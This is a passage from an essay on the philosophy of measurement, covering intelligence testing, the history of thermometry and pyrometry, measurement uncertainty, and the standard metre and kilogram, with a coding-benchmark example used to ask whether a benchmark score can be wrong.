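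A simplified version with two abilities shows how this can produce the correlation. Let *K*₁ and *K*₂ be the levels that memory and vocabulary would reach on their own, and suppose that each also gains a fraction *m* of the other's level. The levels that a child ends up with are then

*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *m* *x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *m* *x*₁.

Solving these equations gives *x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *m* *K*₂) / (1 − *m*²), and the same for *x*₂ with the two *K*s exchanged. If *K*₁ and *K*₂ have the same variance among children and are uncorrelated, the correlation between *x*₁ and *x*₂ is 2*m* / (1 + *m*²). For *m* = 0.3 it is 0.55, although nothing in the model causes both abilities.

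If minds work like this, the total score on an intelligence test is an index, like the Dow Jones average. The Dow summarises share prices but does not cause them, and there is no hidden quantity that its formula could fail to measure. In that sense, intelligence is whatever the tests measure.

Improving a test means something different under each model. If there is a *g*, adding more subtests that depend on it measures the same thing more precisely. If there is only an index, a new subtest produces a different index, and the best index may simply be the one that best predicts success at school or work. Test designers could add computational thinking because society has come to value it. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that even the number of books a person owns might be included in the index.

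An index can still contain mistakes. If someone enters a share price as 130 instead of 103, the published Dow is wrong, even though a formula defines it. Similarly, a wrong entry in the key to a vocabulary test makes the total wrong, provided that the vocabulary score measures something real. The three psychologists allow for this, since they think a component such as working memory may well depend on identifiable processes in the brain, even if *g* does not exist. A coding benchmark could also be an index, and the programmer could still be right about each of her ten items.

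The argument depends on the mutualism model, a theory of how minds develop that could be false. Boring explained the agreement between tests by a common factor, so his new defenders defend his definition by rejecting that explanation. They also doubt that "measurement" is the right word for computing an index. If it isn't, they have explained how one intelligence test can be more useful than another, but not how one can measure intelligence better than another.

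The table shows what a defender can say in four cases: someone writes down 57 instead of 75, a thermometer consistently reads two degrees too high, a quiz's answer key contains a wrong answer, and scientists replace one procedure with another.

| Defender's account | Misreading | Miscalibration | Wrong answer key | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections belong to the procedure | Error in execution | Error, if the instructions require a check against a standard | Error, if the instructions ask for right answers and not just keyed ones | New concept |
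| Old and new procedures agree | A repeat reading exposes it | Two instruments disagree, but either could be at fault | Two keys, two concepts | Better if finer, steadier or wider in range |
| Provisional tool | Error | Error | Error | Better evidence about the same thing |
| Judged by use | Error in execution | Less useful scale | Usually a less useful key | Better if more useful |
| Checked by heating, melting and the like | Error | Error, if large enough to notice | Error, if people can try out the answers | Better if it fits what people can do and observe |
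| Index with no common cause | Error | Error in a component only | Error in a component only | Better if it predicts more |

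## How can an instrument be corrected when no one has the true value?

If two thermometers give different readings, either could be wrong, and nobody has a list of true temperatures to check them against. Thermometer makers met this problem when they filled their tubes with different liquids. They marked 0 where the liquid stood in melting ice and 100 where it stood in boiling water, and divided the length in between into a hundred equal parts. A table in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Hasok Chang's book of that name, shows a mercury thermometer reading 50 where an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26.

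The three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers marked them to agree there. To choose among them, we would have to know which liquid expands by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature. But nobody can tell whether two rises are equal without a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. We see the height of the liquid, *Y*, and want the temperature, *X*, so we need a law *X* = *f*(*Y*). To test the law, we would have to know both *X* and *Y* in several cases, but we only see *Y*.

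Other quantities have the same problem. As Tal explains, physicists can't test a theory of mass without a reliable way of measuring mass, and they can't judge whether a method is reliable without knowing how mass relates to force and motion. Even the test of mixing hot and cold water is circular. Expecting equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 to end up at exactly 50, rather than just somewhere in between, assumes that water takes up as much heat going from 0 to 50 as from 50 to 100, and checking that also takes a thermometer.

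The physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly. On his view, scientists choose a liquid, and "equal rises in temperature" then means whatever that liquid shows. This view, called conventionalism, is milder than Bridgman's because the convention settles only this part of the meaning of temperature. But like Bridgman's, it makes the chosen liquid immune to criticism, since by convention the liquid can't expand unevenly. Tal objects that conventionalists treat these choices as matters of convenience, while the scientists who made them had reasons from their experiments.

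### Regnault's comparisons

The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault did experiments of this kind in the 1840s. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, he gave up trying to prove that one kind of thermometer gave the true scale, and instead tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another when they were made differently. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other.

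Regnault needed only one assumption about temperature, that a bath of hot oil has one temperature at a time. If two mercury thermometers in the bath differ by 5°C, we know that at least one is wrong, even if we don't know which one or what the true temperature is.

A strict operationalist would have to say that each kind of thermometer glass defines its own concept of temperature. On that view, "temperature is what a mercury thermometer shows" never defined a single quantity, and the operationalist could not tell from mercury thermometers alone which kind of glass the definition should specify.

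Regnault's test can rule out an instrument, but an instrument can pass it and still be wrong, because all his air thermometers could have departed from an even scale in the same way. According to NYU, Regnault didn't establish that air expands in proportion to temperature, and his comparisons went only to about 340°C.

### Wedgwood's clay

Mercury boils at about 357°C and potters work at much higher temperatures, so Josiah Wedgwood could not use an ordinary mercury thermometer to measure the heat in his kilns. According to the Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023), he first judged it by how pieces of material changed colour, and by 1782 had switched to how much small pieces of clay shrank. Clay stays shrunk after firing, so he could take a piece out of the kiln, let it cool and measure it in a gauge. The more it had shrunk, the higher the reading on his scale.

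At this stage, Wedgwood's degrees were almost purely an operational definition, but he also wanted to convert them to Fahrenheit. Clay doesn't begin to shrink until it is red hot, so the two scales had no range in common. He connected them using the expansion of a piece of silver, which could be compared with mercury at the low end and with clay at the high end. Linda Hall Library's *Josiah Wedgwood* reports that he concluded in 1784 that each of his degrees was worth 130°F and that his scale began at about 1,080°F. He had found that cast iron melts at 130 on his scale, so the conversion put its melting point at 1,077 + 130 × 130 = 17,977°F.

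According to Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace*, serious doubts about Wedgwood's temperature scale arose only after he died in 1795. The French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau built an instrument in which an expanding platinum bar pushed a lever. He compared it with the mercury thermometer and with clay pieces up to the melting point of antimony. He then reduced the value of Wedgwood's degree to 62.5°F and the start of the scale to 517°F. Above antimony's melting point, he assumed that the clay kept shrinking evenly.

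In 1830 Daniell argued against both men in *On a New Register-Pyrometer, for Measuring the Expansions of Solids*. Wedgwood had described the zero of his scale as a red heat visible in daylight. Guyton's conversion put that heat at 517°F, which is below the melting point of lead and the boiling point of mercury. Daniell pointed out that this can't be right. Anyone who has melted lead knows that it doesn't have to glow first, so one can see that something is wrong with the conversion without a theory of high temperatures.

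Daniell's second argument relied on a different kind of measurement. The French chemists Clément and Desormes had put very hot metal into ice or water and calculated its original temperature from how much ice melted or how much the water warmed. Daniell had already estimated melting points from the expansion of a metal bar, without knowing of their work. The table gives the figures in degrees Fahrenheit, with modern values from the NYU slides.

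| Source of the figure | Method | Copper melts at | Cast iron melts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedgwood | Clay, 130°F per degree | 4,587 | 17,977 |
| Guyton | Clay, 62.5°F per degree | 2,205 | 8,696 |
| Daniell | Expansion of a metal bar | 2,548 | 3,479 |
| Clément and Desormes | Heat given to ice or water | 2,294 | 3,164 |
| Modern value | | 1,984 | 2,100–2,190 |

Guyton answered that the figures Clément and Desormes had published differed from his mostly because the procedures differed, and that they supported his correction if one allowed for this and took averages. Daniell thought that the clay pieces could still be partly used. Calculated from the new figures for iron, a clay degree came to about 20°F. Silver, which Wedgwood had found to melt at 28 on his scale, would then melt at about 1,650°F, compared with the modern value of about 1,763°F.

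Daniell's measurements won out over Wedgwood's, but he couldn't have known that his thermometer was better. Chang, quoted in the NYU slides, says that each of the standards that Wedgwood's critics preferred "was as poorly established as Wedgwood's own". Daniell had to assume that metal keeps expanding evenly far above the temperatures at which anyone had checked it, and Clément and Desormes had to assume that hot iron gives up the same amount of heat for each degree that it cools. Chang thinks the critics' main strength was that they agreed with each other. Their agreement is a reason to believe them, because if both assumptions were false, there would be no obvious reason for the two errors to be the same size. But it isn't proof, and the last row of the table shows how far both were from the modern figure.

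### Correcting the tradition one starts from

Scientists escape from the circle by a process Chang calls epistemic iteration. They start with an unproven standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

People first judged heat by touch. Then they built thermoscopes, unnumbered devices in which a column of liquid or air moves when it gets hotter. They trusted thermoscopes at first because the column usually rose when things felt hotter, but they could then use thermoscopes to correct touch. Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in snow and cold to a hand that has been in hot water, while the thermoscope shows the same height both times. People kept trusting the thermoscope even though it disagreed with touch. Numbered thermometers came next, and Regnault chose between them by requiring that they agree with one another.

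According to the NYU slides, Chang sets two conditions for extending a measurement into a new range. The new standard has to fit whatever the concept already means in that range, and it has to agree with the old standard where both apply. Bridgman had already set the second condition. Daniell's argument about red heat uses the first. That condition cannot apply under Bridgman's definition, because a concept has no meaning in a range until someone has a procedure for measuring it there.

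Unlike a circular argument, an iteration can end each round with something different from what it started with. For example, one can find the square root of 2 by starting with 1 and repeatedly replacing the current guess *x* with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. This gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, and a bad first guess would have done almost as well. The analogy with temperature is imperfect, because mathematicians can check their answer by squaring it, whereas scientists working on temperature could see only that their instruments and theories fitted together better than before. Tal doubts that well-being questionnaires can improve by the same process, partly because people disagree on ethical grounds about what such questionnaires should cover. Coding ability seems to me to fall somewhere between temperature and well-being.

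Scientists can also trust a tradition too much. The naturalist Johann Gmelin travelled in Siberia between 1733 and 1743 and recorded temperatures down to −120°F. In a passage quoted in the NYU slides, he said he had no doubt about them because a thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". But the mercury in his thermometer had frozen, and mercury shrinks when it freezes, so his readings were too low. Joseph Adam Braun first saw solid mercury in St Petersburg in the winter of 1759–60, after cooling it with nitric acid and snow. In 1781–82 Thomas Hutchins, at Fort Albany in what is now Canada, put a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury. The mercury outside froze first, so the thermometer was still working when it showed the freezing point, −40°F.

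That still left the question of whether mercury contracts evenly all the way down to its freezing point. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet approached it with a thermocouple, a pair of metals that produces an electric current when their junction is at a different temperature from the rest. He had checked it against an air thermometer in the cold. It put the freezing point at −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers were all within half a degree of that. (The two temperature scales happen to coincide at −40.)

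Gmelin had followed his procedure correctly. People could reject his figure without knowing how cold Siberia really was, because they had learned that his instrument wasn't working as he thought.

### From a reading to a result

In recent decades, philosophers who study standards laboratories have based a general account of measurement on this. They treat a measurement as an inference that depends on a model of the instrument, a simplified description of how the instrument responds to the object and its surroundings. The inference goes from an indication, which is what the instrument displays, to an outcome, which is a claim about the object with an uncertainty attached.

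Mari and Giordani, in *Modeling measurement*, explain the steps with a spring that measures force. Suppose that its pointer stands at 50 mm with nothing on it. Someone hangs up weights that pull with forces of 10 and 20 newtons (the newton is the unit of force), and the pointer moves to 90 and 130 mm. This is calibration, and it gives the relation

pointer position = 50 + 4 × force.

To measure an unknown force, one uses the same relation backwards. If the pointer stands at 74 mm (the indication), the calculated force is (74 − 50)/4 = 6 newtons (the outcome). A person who misreads the pointer gets the indication wrong. If the spring has weakened since the calibration, the indication of 74 mm is correct but the outcome is false.

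The spring can be checked in two ways. Someone can hang the same object on it many times and see how much the readings scatter, without knowing the force. She can also hang up the 10-newton weight again a year later, and if the pointer now stops at 93 mm, the calibration is out of date. This second check takes the value of the weight for granted. That value usually comes from a comparison with a better weight, and so on up to a primary standard.

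Mari and Giordani list the number of right answers on a test as one kind of indication. The programmer's model passed the hidden tests on 130 of the 200 coding items. On this account, that count is a correct indication, and finding ten faulty items doesn't change it. The claim that 65% of the programs it wrote work is an outcome. It depends on a model of the benchmark in which the hidden tests accept all working code and nothing else, and she has found ten items where this is false. Her colleagues were right that the score couldn't be wrong if they meant only the indication.

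Daniell's instrument of 1830 is a good early example of correction with two unknowns. He put a metal bar 6.5 inches long into a tube of black-lead earthenware. When he heated it, the bar pushed a porcelain peg forward, and the peg stayed there after everything cooled. But the tube also expanded, so the peg's movement equaled the expansion of the bar minus the expansion of the tube, and nobody knew how much the tube expanded.

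Daniell heated the instrument in boiling mercury. From measurements published by Dulong and Petit, he calculated that a platinum bar should have grown by 0.01947 inch. The peg had moved only 0.01163 inch, so he attributed the remaining 0.00784 to the expansion of the tube. He then did the same with an iron bar, which should have grown by 0.02914 inch. The peg moved 0.02036, leaving 0.00878 for the tube. The two figures for the tube were almost the same, even though the metals expand by very different amounts, and he used the average. A tube from another maker expanded by only about half as much, so he recommended calibrating every tube separately.

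He also did the experiment with more metals in boiling water, and found that iron gave too low a figure for both kinds of tube. He suspected that the published expansion of iron, one of the reference values he was using to calibrate the instrument, was too small. He was probably mistaken, because modern handbooks give a value very close to it. Disagreement shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but scientists can easily misjudge which one to change.

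### A steel rule on a warm day

A steel rule has marks that are correct at 20°C. On a day when both the rule and the workshop are at 30°C, a machinist holds it against a bar and reads 1000.00 mm. Like the surveyor's rod in summer, the rule has grown. If its steel expands by 11.5 millionths of its length for each kelvin (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius), the part between 0 and the 1000 mark is longer than a metre by

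1000 mm × 11.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 10 = 0.115 mm,

so the length of the bar at that moment is about 1000.115 mm.

The correction depends on two numbers that the machinist doesn't know exactly. Suppose that her thermometer has an uncertainty of 1 K. An error of that size would change the result by 1000 × 11.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 1 = 0.0115 mm. Suppose also that the expansion coefficient has an uncertainty of 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ per kelvin. Over ten degrees, this would change the result by 1000 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 10 = 0.005 mm. The two have nothing to do with each other, so they are unlikely both to be at their worst in the same direction, and metrologists add their squares instead of adding them directly:

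√(0.0115² + 0.005²) = 0.0125 mm.

If these are the only sources of uncertainty that matter, she can report 1000.115 mm, with an uncertainty of 0.0125 mm. Most of that uncertainty comes from the thermometer, so a better thermometer would help her more than a more accurate expansion coefficient for steel.

She still has to say which length she means. If she wants the bar's length once it cools to 20°C, the answer depends on what it is made of. A bar of the same steel as the rule will shrink exactly as much as the rule does, to 1000.00 mm, the figure she first read. An aluminium bar shrinks about twice as much, to about 999.885 mm. The same reading can therefore lead to three different results, all correct, because they answer different questions. Metrologists call the quantity one intends to measure the measurand, and they say that a vague description of it adds uncertainty that no improvement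 to the rule will remove.

The correction also shows why the circle of theory and measurement does so little harm here. The machinist needs a thermometer to correct the rule, and a thermometer maker needs a rule to mark his tubes. Suppose her thermometer is wrong by a whole degree. Her corrected length is then wrong by 0.0115 mm in a metre, or about one part in 90,000. If someone uses that length to mark a new thermometer, at a set number of millimetres per degree, the 100° mark will be off by about a thousandth of a degree, almost a thousand times less than the error in her thermometer. Even with a perfect rule, though, we couldn't tell whether mercury or alcohol expands evenly.

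Now suppose that a second laboratory measures the bar at the same moment with a laser and gets 1000.118 mm, with an uncertainty of 0.002 mm. The two results differ by 0.003 mm, which is well within the uncertainty of that difference, √(0.0125² + 0.002²) or about 0.0127 mm, so there is no sign of an error. But if the machinist had forgotten about temperature and claimed 1000.00 mm with an uncertainty of 0.01 mm, the results would have differed by more than ten times the combined uncertainty. At least one laboratory would have to be wrong about how its instrument works. If the difference vanishes at 20°C and grows by 0.0115 mm with each degree, the rate at which steel expands in separate heating experiments, the laboratories can be fairly sure that the error comes from the rule.

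In this account, people detect errors when instruments, or models of them, disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow. This only works if laboratories state their uncertainties honestly, because overly wide ones, such as giving every length "to within a metre", would hide discrepancies. Tal notes that the choice between ways of standardising time therefore depends partly on testing whether the uncertainties that laboratories claim for their atomic clocks are compatible with one another.

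### Error and uncertainty in the official vocabulary

The third edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology, corrected in 2012, describes a shift from an Error Approach to an Uncertainty Approach. In the Error Approach, the bar has a true length, each measurement departs from it by some error, and the aim is to get as close to it as possible. In the Uncertainty Approach, the aim is to find the range of values that one can reasonably assign to the bar, given what one knows. The vocabulary defines uncertainty as the "dispersion of the quantity values being attributed" to the measurand, without mentioning a true value.

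The international guide to uncertainty, first published in 1993, had already moved partly in this direction. Traditional error analysis kept random and systematic errors apart and had no agreed rule for combining them. The guide sorts uncertainties by how people estimate them. Type A estimates come from statistics on repeated readings, and Type B estimates come from anything else, such as a handbook or a calibration certificate. The guide expresses both as standard deviations and combines them by the same method, as in the steel rule example.

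One can object that this blurs a real difference. If the machinist's rule is made of a steel that expands by 12 millionths per kelvin and she uses 11.5, each measurement she makes at 30°C will be 0.005 mm too small, however many she averages. The guide allows for this. Its standard deviation for the coefficient describes her uncertainty about the steel, not variation in the steel from one reading to the next.

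Even after the shift, the vocabulary defines accuracy as closeness to a true value. Because it treats true values as unknowable, it says that accuracy has no numerical value, though instrument makers print accuracy figures in their catalogues. The guide calls the word "true" unnecessary, because the true value of a quantity is just its value. Mari and Giordani find it strange to treat the true value as unknowable and also as identical to a best estimate, which is known.

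They argue that metrologists need both approaches. To find the area of a sheet of paper, we treat it as a rectangle and multiply its sides. A rectangle of 210 by 297 mm has an area of exactly 62,370 mm², but real paper has slightly crooked edges, and the uncertainty covers the mismatch between the paper and the rectangle. They also think that instruments make errors in a straightforward sense, and that people discover these errors by testing an instrument on an object whose value they take as known.

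### Does anyone need the true value?

Realists about measurement say that the bar had a length before anyone measured it, and that a correction is good if it brings the figure closer to that length. They often compare measurements to arrows, which are precise if they land close together and accurate if they land close to the bull's eye. But in science nobody can see the bull's eye, so we can tell how tightly the arrows cluster but not whether they cluster in the right place.

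Coherentists reply that we don't need access to the true value. On their view, a result is accurate when the values one can reasonably attribute to the quantity, given the available instruments, theories and other evidence, lie close together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the philosopher Paul Teller goes further and argues that the quantities physicists measure have no definite values. The phrase "the speed of sound in air" assumes uniform composition, temperature and pressure, which no real air has. No amount of added detail would make the description pick out a quantity with one exact value. Teller concludes that accuracy is a useful idealisation, which scientists use to check whether their results are consistent.

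Teller's argument seems right about exact values. The ends of a steel bar are rough, so nothing makes its length 1000.1150000 mm rather than 1000.1150001 mm. But the machinist's correction requires only that the bar was not 1000.00 mm long at 30°C, and a realist can say that this was a fact about the bar even if its length is slightly indefinite.

A realist's best argument is probably that independent methods converge. It would be surprising for methods based on the expansion of metal and the melting of ice to give similar figures for the melting point of iron if there were no such temperature to measure. Coherentists can answer that the agreement isn't surprising, because scientists adjust their methods until the results agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the historian Thomas Kuhn. John Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions at first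 conflicted with some of the best measurements, but chemists accepted it anyway and used it to improve their techniques until the measurements fitted.

Scientists can't always get the agreement they want. Regnault couldn't make mercury thermometers agree by deciding to trust mercury. Kuhn himself thought that precise measurement matters largely because it reveals discrepancies that persist whatever scientists do and eventually lead to a crisis in the theory. So scientists create agreement only in part, and a coherentist has to say something about the world to explain why some adjustments fail.

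The outcome of the dispute between realists and coherentists makes little difference to a strict operationalist. Both sides say that the uncorrected figure for the bar was wrong, and both treat the rule and the laser as two ways of measuring one length, which a strict operationalist has to deny.

### When all the instruments share a bias

Suppose several instruments measure a quantity whose value is *T*, and each has its own small error *e* as well as a bias *b* that they all share. Instrument 1 gives *T* + *b* + *e*₁ and instrument 2 gives *T* + *b* + *e*₂. Their readings differ by *e*₁ − *e*₂, which doesn't include *b*, so comparing such instruments can't reveal the bias, however many there are.

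A workshop that has only steel rules is in this position on a warm day. All of them give 1000.00 mm for the bar, within a few hundredths, and buying more would make the staff more confident without revealing the error. Even a cheap brass rule would be more useful. It would be less accurate than the steel ones, but its error would be different. Brass expands by about 19 millionths per kelvin, so at 30°C the brass rule would give about 999.925 mm. The two metals would agree at 20°C and drift apart as the workshop warmed up, which would lead the staff to suspect heat.

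Daniell was less successful with iron. He found it "highly satisfactory" that his two metals gave consistent results for the tube, and he was pleased that his melting points were close to those of Clément and Desormes. Their figures for cast iron, 3,164 and 3,479°F, differ by about 300 degrees, but both are roughly 1,000 degrees or more above the modern range. Cast irons vary in melting point, but not by enough to explain the error, and both figures for copper were also hundreds of degrees too high. The two methods worked differently, but both extended a rule to very high temperatures when people had checked it only at lower ones.

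Coherentists who equate accuracy with agreement among the available methods would have to call the 1830 figures fairly accurate, and they were not. A better coherentist answer is that Daniell and the French chemists had good reason to believe their figures, but scientists later found methods that fitted together better, and by those methods the old figures were wrong. This answer implies that the question in 1830 was about iron, not about how well the methods of the time agreed. Realists can say this more simply, since iron melted at the same temperature then as it does now.

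The philosopher Hans Reichenbach imagined a bias that no method could ever reveal, a force that distorts all objects equally, including measuring rods, when they are moved from place to place. No comparison could detect it, because whatever was used for the comparison would change as well. Reichenbach therefore held that the statement "a rod keeps its length when it is moved" is neither true nor false, and that physicists adopt it as a rule. A realist may insist that the rod either changes or doesn't. No experiment can settle that question, but laboratories can still correct a ruler for temperature without an answer to it.

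A bias shared by several benchmarks can usually be found with a different kind of check. If a second coding benchmark also took its hidden tests from the original software projects, including checks for exact wording that the task never mentions, the two benchmarks might rank models in nearly the same order while both rejected working code. A third benchmark built the same way would add little. A programmer who reads and runs the code also makes mistakes, but she is unlikely to make the same ones as the hidden tests.

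## Can a primary standard be wrong?

People check a ruler or a weight through a chain of comparisons that ends at a primary standard, the object or procedure that sets the unit's value. From 1889 to 1960 the metre was the distance between two scratches on a platinum-iridium bar at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures in Sèvres, near Paris. From 1889 to 2019 the kilogram was the mass of a small cylinder of the same alloy, kept in the same place. If an operational definition protects any statement from error, it should protect the statement that this cylinder has a mass of one kilogram.

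### Wittgenstein's metre

In §50 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that the standard metre in Paris is the one thing of which we can say neither that it is one metre long nor that it is not. He added that this gives the bar no remarkable property and only marks "its peculiar role in the game of measuring with a metre-rule". He compared it with a sample of the colour sepia, sealed from the air in Paris, where "sepia" means the colour of that sample. It would then make no sense to say that the sample is sepia or that it isn't.

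Müller (2023), in *The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre*, explains the reasoning that seems to lie behind the remark. Suppose "this is *x* metres long" means "this is *x* times as long as that", said while pointing at the bar. A table is then two metres long if the bar fits along it twice. Applied to the bar itself, the statement becomes "this is as long as this", which is uninformative. Later in the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a man who insists he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it.

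A strict operationalist would say that the bar is one metre long and that this result can't be wrong. On the usual reading of §50, there is no result to be right or wrong. On either view, nobody could report that the bar had become too short.

Müller doubts that Wittgenstein believed the remark, because the passage attacks an idea from Wittgenstein's early work, that the world consists of simple elements whose existence one can neither assert nor deny, and uses the metre only as an illustration. Wittgenstein had also trained as an engineer, and would have known where to look up how people really use length standards. Most commentators take the remark as his own view, but the argument needs an answer whether or not he believed it.

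### Fixing the reference

Saul Kripke gave the best-known answer in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970. Wittgenstein had claimed that we can't say the standard metre bar in Paris is one metre long, or that it isn't. Kripke thought he must be wrong. If the bar is 39.37 inches long, he asked, and inches have their own standard, why isn't it one metre long? He explained the mistake by distinguishing between using a definition to give a term's meaning and using it to fix what the term refers to.

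A definition can give the meaning of a word. If "one metre" is short for "the length of the bar", then the bar is one metre long in any situation we can imagine. A definition can also fix the reference of a word. Then people use the bar at a certain moment, *t*₀, to pick out a length, and "one metre" names that length from then on, even when they talk about situations in which the bar is longer or shorter.

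Platinum-iridium expands by about 9 millionths of its length per degree. Suppose someone had warmed the bar by ten degrees just before *t*₀. Kripke would say that the bar would have been 1.00009 metres long, because "metre" is our name for the length it actually had at *t*₀. If "one metre" meant "the length of the bar", the warmed bar would have been exactly one metre long, and unwarmed objects would have been slightly shorter in metres.

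For Kripke, "the bar is one metre long at *t*₀" is true but might have been false. He also thought that whoever made the stipulation knows it *a priori*, without having to investigate. This surprised many philosophers, who had assumed that anything one can know without investigation could not have been false. For measurement, the date matters because the stipulation guarantees the bar's length only at *t*₀. The next day, "the bar is one metre long" is an ordinary claim, and it may be false if someone has dropped the bar.

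### Salmon's caveman

Salmon (1988), in *How to Measure the Standard Metre*, agreed with Kripke that the bar might have had another length, but denied that anyone can know its length *a priori*. Suppose a man who has never seen the bar announces that "one metre" will refer to its length. He can be sure that the sentence "the bar is one metre long" is true. But he may not know whether the bar is as long as a pencil or a ship, so he doesn't know the fact the sentence describes. To know that, he has to see the bar or hear about it from someone who has.

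Salmon then raised a puzzle that gives Wittgenstein some support. A caveman who lives before there are any units of length picks up a straight stick, calls its length one metre, and scratches fractions onto it. His neighbours make copies and use them to measure things. Does the caveman know how long the stick is? If he doesn't, he can't find out how long anything else is, because measuring his spear tells him only the ratio of its length to the stick's. If he does, he must have learned it just by looking, since every measure he could check the stick against derives from the stick. But looking isn't enough to tell him exactly how long his spear is, and choosing the stick as the standard can't have given him a special way of knowing its length.

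Salmon tentatively proposes that what counts as knowing how long something is depends on the purpose. Within the caveman's practice, it means knowing the ratio of the thing's length to the stick's. The stick's ratio to itself is one, so looking at the stick is a limiting case of measuring it. Someone who asks from outside the practice how long the stick "really" is wants a comparison with a higher standard, which the caveman doesn't have.

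Pollock (2004), in *Wittgenstein on The Standard Metre*, defended Wittgenstein against both Kripke and Salmon. According to *On the Measurability of Measurement Standards* (Maguire and Maguire, 2018), Pollock holds that measuring is only comparing a thing with an arbitrarily chosen standard. On this view, there is no further fact about length for the caveman to miss, and it makes no sense to apply the standard to itself.

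Maguire and Maguire accept that measurement consists of comparisons and that the size of the unit is arbitrary, but they deny that the choice of a hard, inert alloy to preserve the unit is arbitrary. They imagine a dictator who makes the length of his beard the new standard, after which bridges fall down and ships sink. People can call this a bad standard only because they expect a standard to stay stable enough to support predictions.

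Measured in beards, every road and door would shrink a little each day and grow suddenly whenever the beard was trimmed. Pollock could answer that this makes the beard inconvenient but not wrong. But anyone who noticed the connection with the trimming would conclude that the beard was changing and the roads were not. That is a claim about the length of the standard, which the decree was supposed to make meaningless.

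Salmon notes in a footnote that people can later check whether the standard has changed by measuring it against a copy, provided they have reason to believe that the copy hasn't. Philosophers still argue about what the caveman knows, and *Engaging Kripke with Wittgenstein* (Gustafsson, Kuusela and Mácha, 2024) is a whole volume on the metre. To decide whether a standard can go wrong, though, we need only settle whether "the standard has changed" can be true and what would be evidence for it.

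### What happened to the real bars

The French revolutionaries meant the metre to be one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the Equator. Two expeditions surveyed part of that distance in the 1790s, and an instrument maker made a platinum bar to match. Later surveys put the whole distance at about 10,002 kilometres, so by the original definition the bar was wrong, about a fifth of a millimetre too short. But surveying the Earth again was so impractical that everyone had come to treat the bar as the metre, and Maguire and Maguire note that the discovery did not change how people used it.

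Even the moment of stipulation is hard to identify. Müller reports that officials presented the bar at a ceremony on 22 June 1799 before it was finished, then sent it back to the workshop for another nine months of polishing. The bar was supposed to have the right length at 0°C, but there is no record that it was kept in ice on the day of the ceremony.

The 1799 bar measured a metre from end to end, so people had to touch its ends to use it, and the ends wore down. The 1889 bar was longer than a metre and marked the length with the two scratches instead. Its definition specified the temperature of melting ice. In 1927 an international conference added that the bar should be under normal atmospheric pressure and rest on two cylinders 571 millimetres apart. These additions are like Bridgman's precautions for the measuring rod and fit operationalism well.

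As with the rod, though, the list of conditions has no natural end. Müller imagines that the standard falls off a table and bends, which makes it 0.1% shorter. If a metre is simply the length of this bar, London and New York are now over five kilometres further apart, sound travels faster, and the two-metre pipe in a shop is longer than two metres, although it still fits in the car, which has grown as well. One could add that the bar counts only when it is straight, then only when it is not worn or corroded, and so on. Eventually one would have to add that it counts only while its length is unchanged, which nobody could check if the bar is the only standard.

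In practice, the metre bar was one of several dozen standards. Its makers produced the bars together, kept one as the prototype, and sent the others to the countries that had signed the treaty. Müller cites a 1963 history of the metre, which reports that later comparisons showed the prototype had shrunk by 0.5 micrometres. He concludes that the network of bars and methods of comparison served the function that philosophers attribute to one bar.

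The copies also fill a gap in Kripke's account. Mácha, in *Who Is Afraid of Truth Gaps*, objects that Kripke doesn't explain how people hold on to a length after *t*₀, since a length, unlike a rod, can't be stored. This problem doesn't arise on Wittgenstein's account, as Mácha reconstructs it, because "metre" refers to the rod at all times, but then one can't say in metres that the rod's length has changed. The copies let people keep track of the 1889 length, but only as accurately as the copies preserved it.

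Maguire and Maguire find further evidence in the 1960 decision to replace the bar with a wavelength of light from krypton. The conference said that the bar no longer defined the metre "with an accuracy adequate for the present needs of metrology", and Maguire and Maguire ask how the foundation of all length measurement could lack accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an operationalist can admit that a procedure gives varying results without admitting that the results are wrong. The scratches on the bar had a width, so two people comparing the same rule with them would get slightly different results.

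### A kilogram that lost its copies

The kilogram is a clearer case because its definition stayed in force for 130 years while evidence against the prototype accumulated. The Bureau kept the prototype cylinder under nested bell jars in a vault and rarely took it out. Other countries had copies made of the same alloy, and the Bureau had some of its own.

In 1988 the Bureau took the prototype out to compare it with the copies and found that their masses had diverged. Maguire and Maguire give the rate as about 0.5 parts per billion a year, which for a kilogram is half a microgram a year, or about 50 micrograms over the century.

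By definition, the prototype still had a mass of exactly one kilogram, so the copies had grown heavier, and so had everything else that hadn't changed in proportion to the prototype. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so if the prototype was what had changed, by 50 parts in a billion, the Earth had gained about 300 trillion tonnes under the definition. According to Maguire and Maguire, the Bureau avoided this conclusion by inferring that the prototype must be unstable and losing mass.

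That inference was not well supported. A balance only compares a copy's mass with the prototype's. If the ratio rises by 50 parts in a billion, the copy may have gained 50 micrograms, the prototype may have lost 50, or both may have gained, with the copy gaining more. It seems more likely that one object changed than that dozens did, but many of the copies could have changed in the same way, because they were all made of the same alloy and their owners used and washed them more often than the Bureau did the prototype. As with the workshop full of steel rules, comparing similar objects couldn't show which had changed or reveal a drift they all shared.

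As with Regnault's thermometers, though, the disagreement showed that something was wrong with at least one of the objects, which was enough to cast doubt on the prototype.

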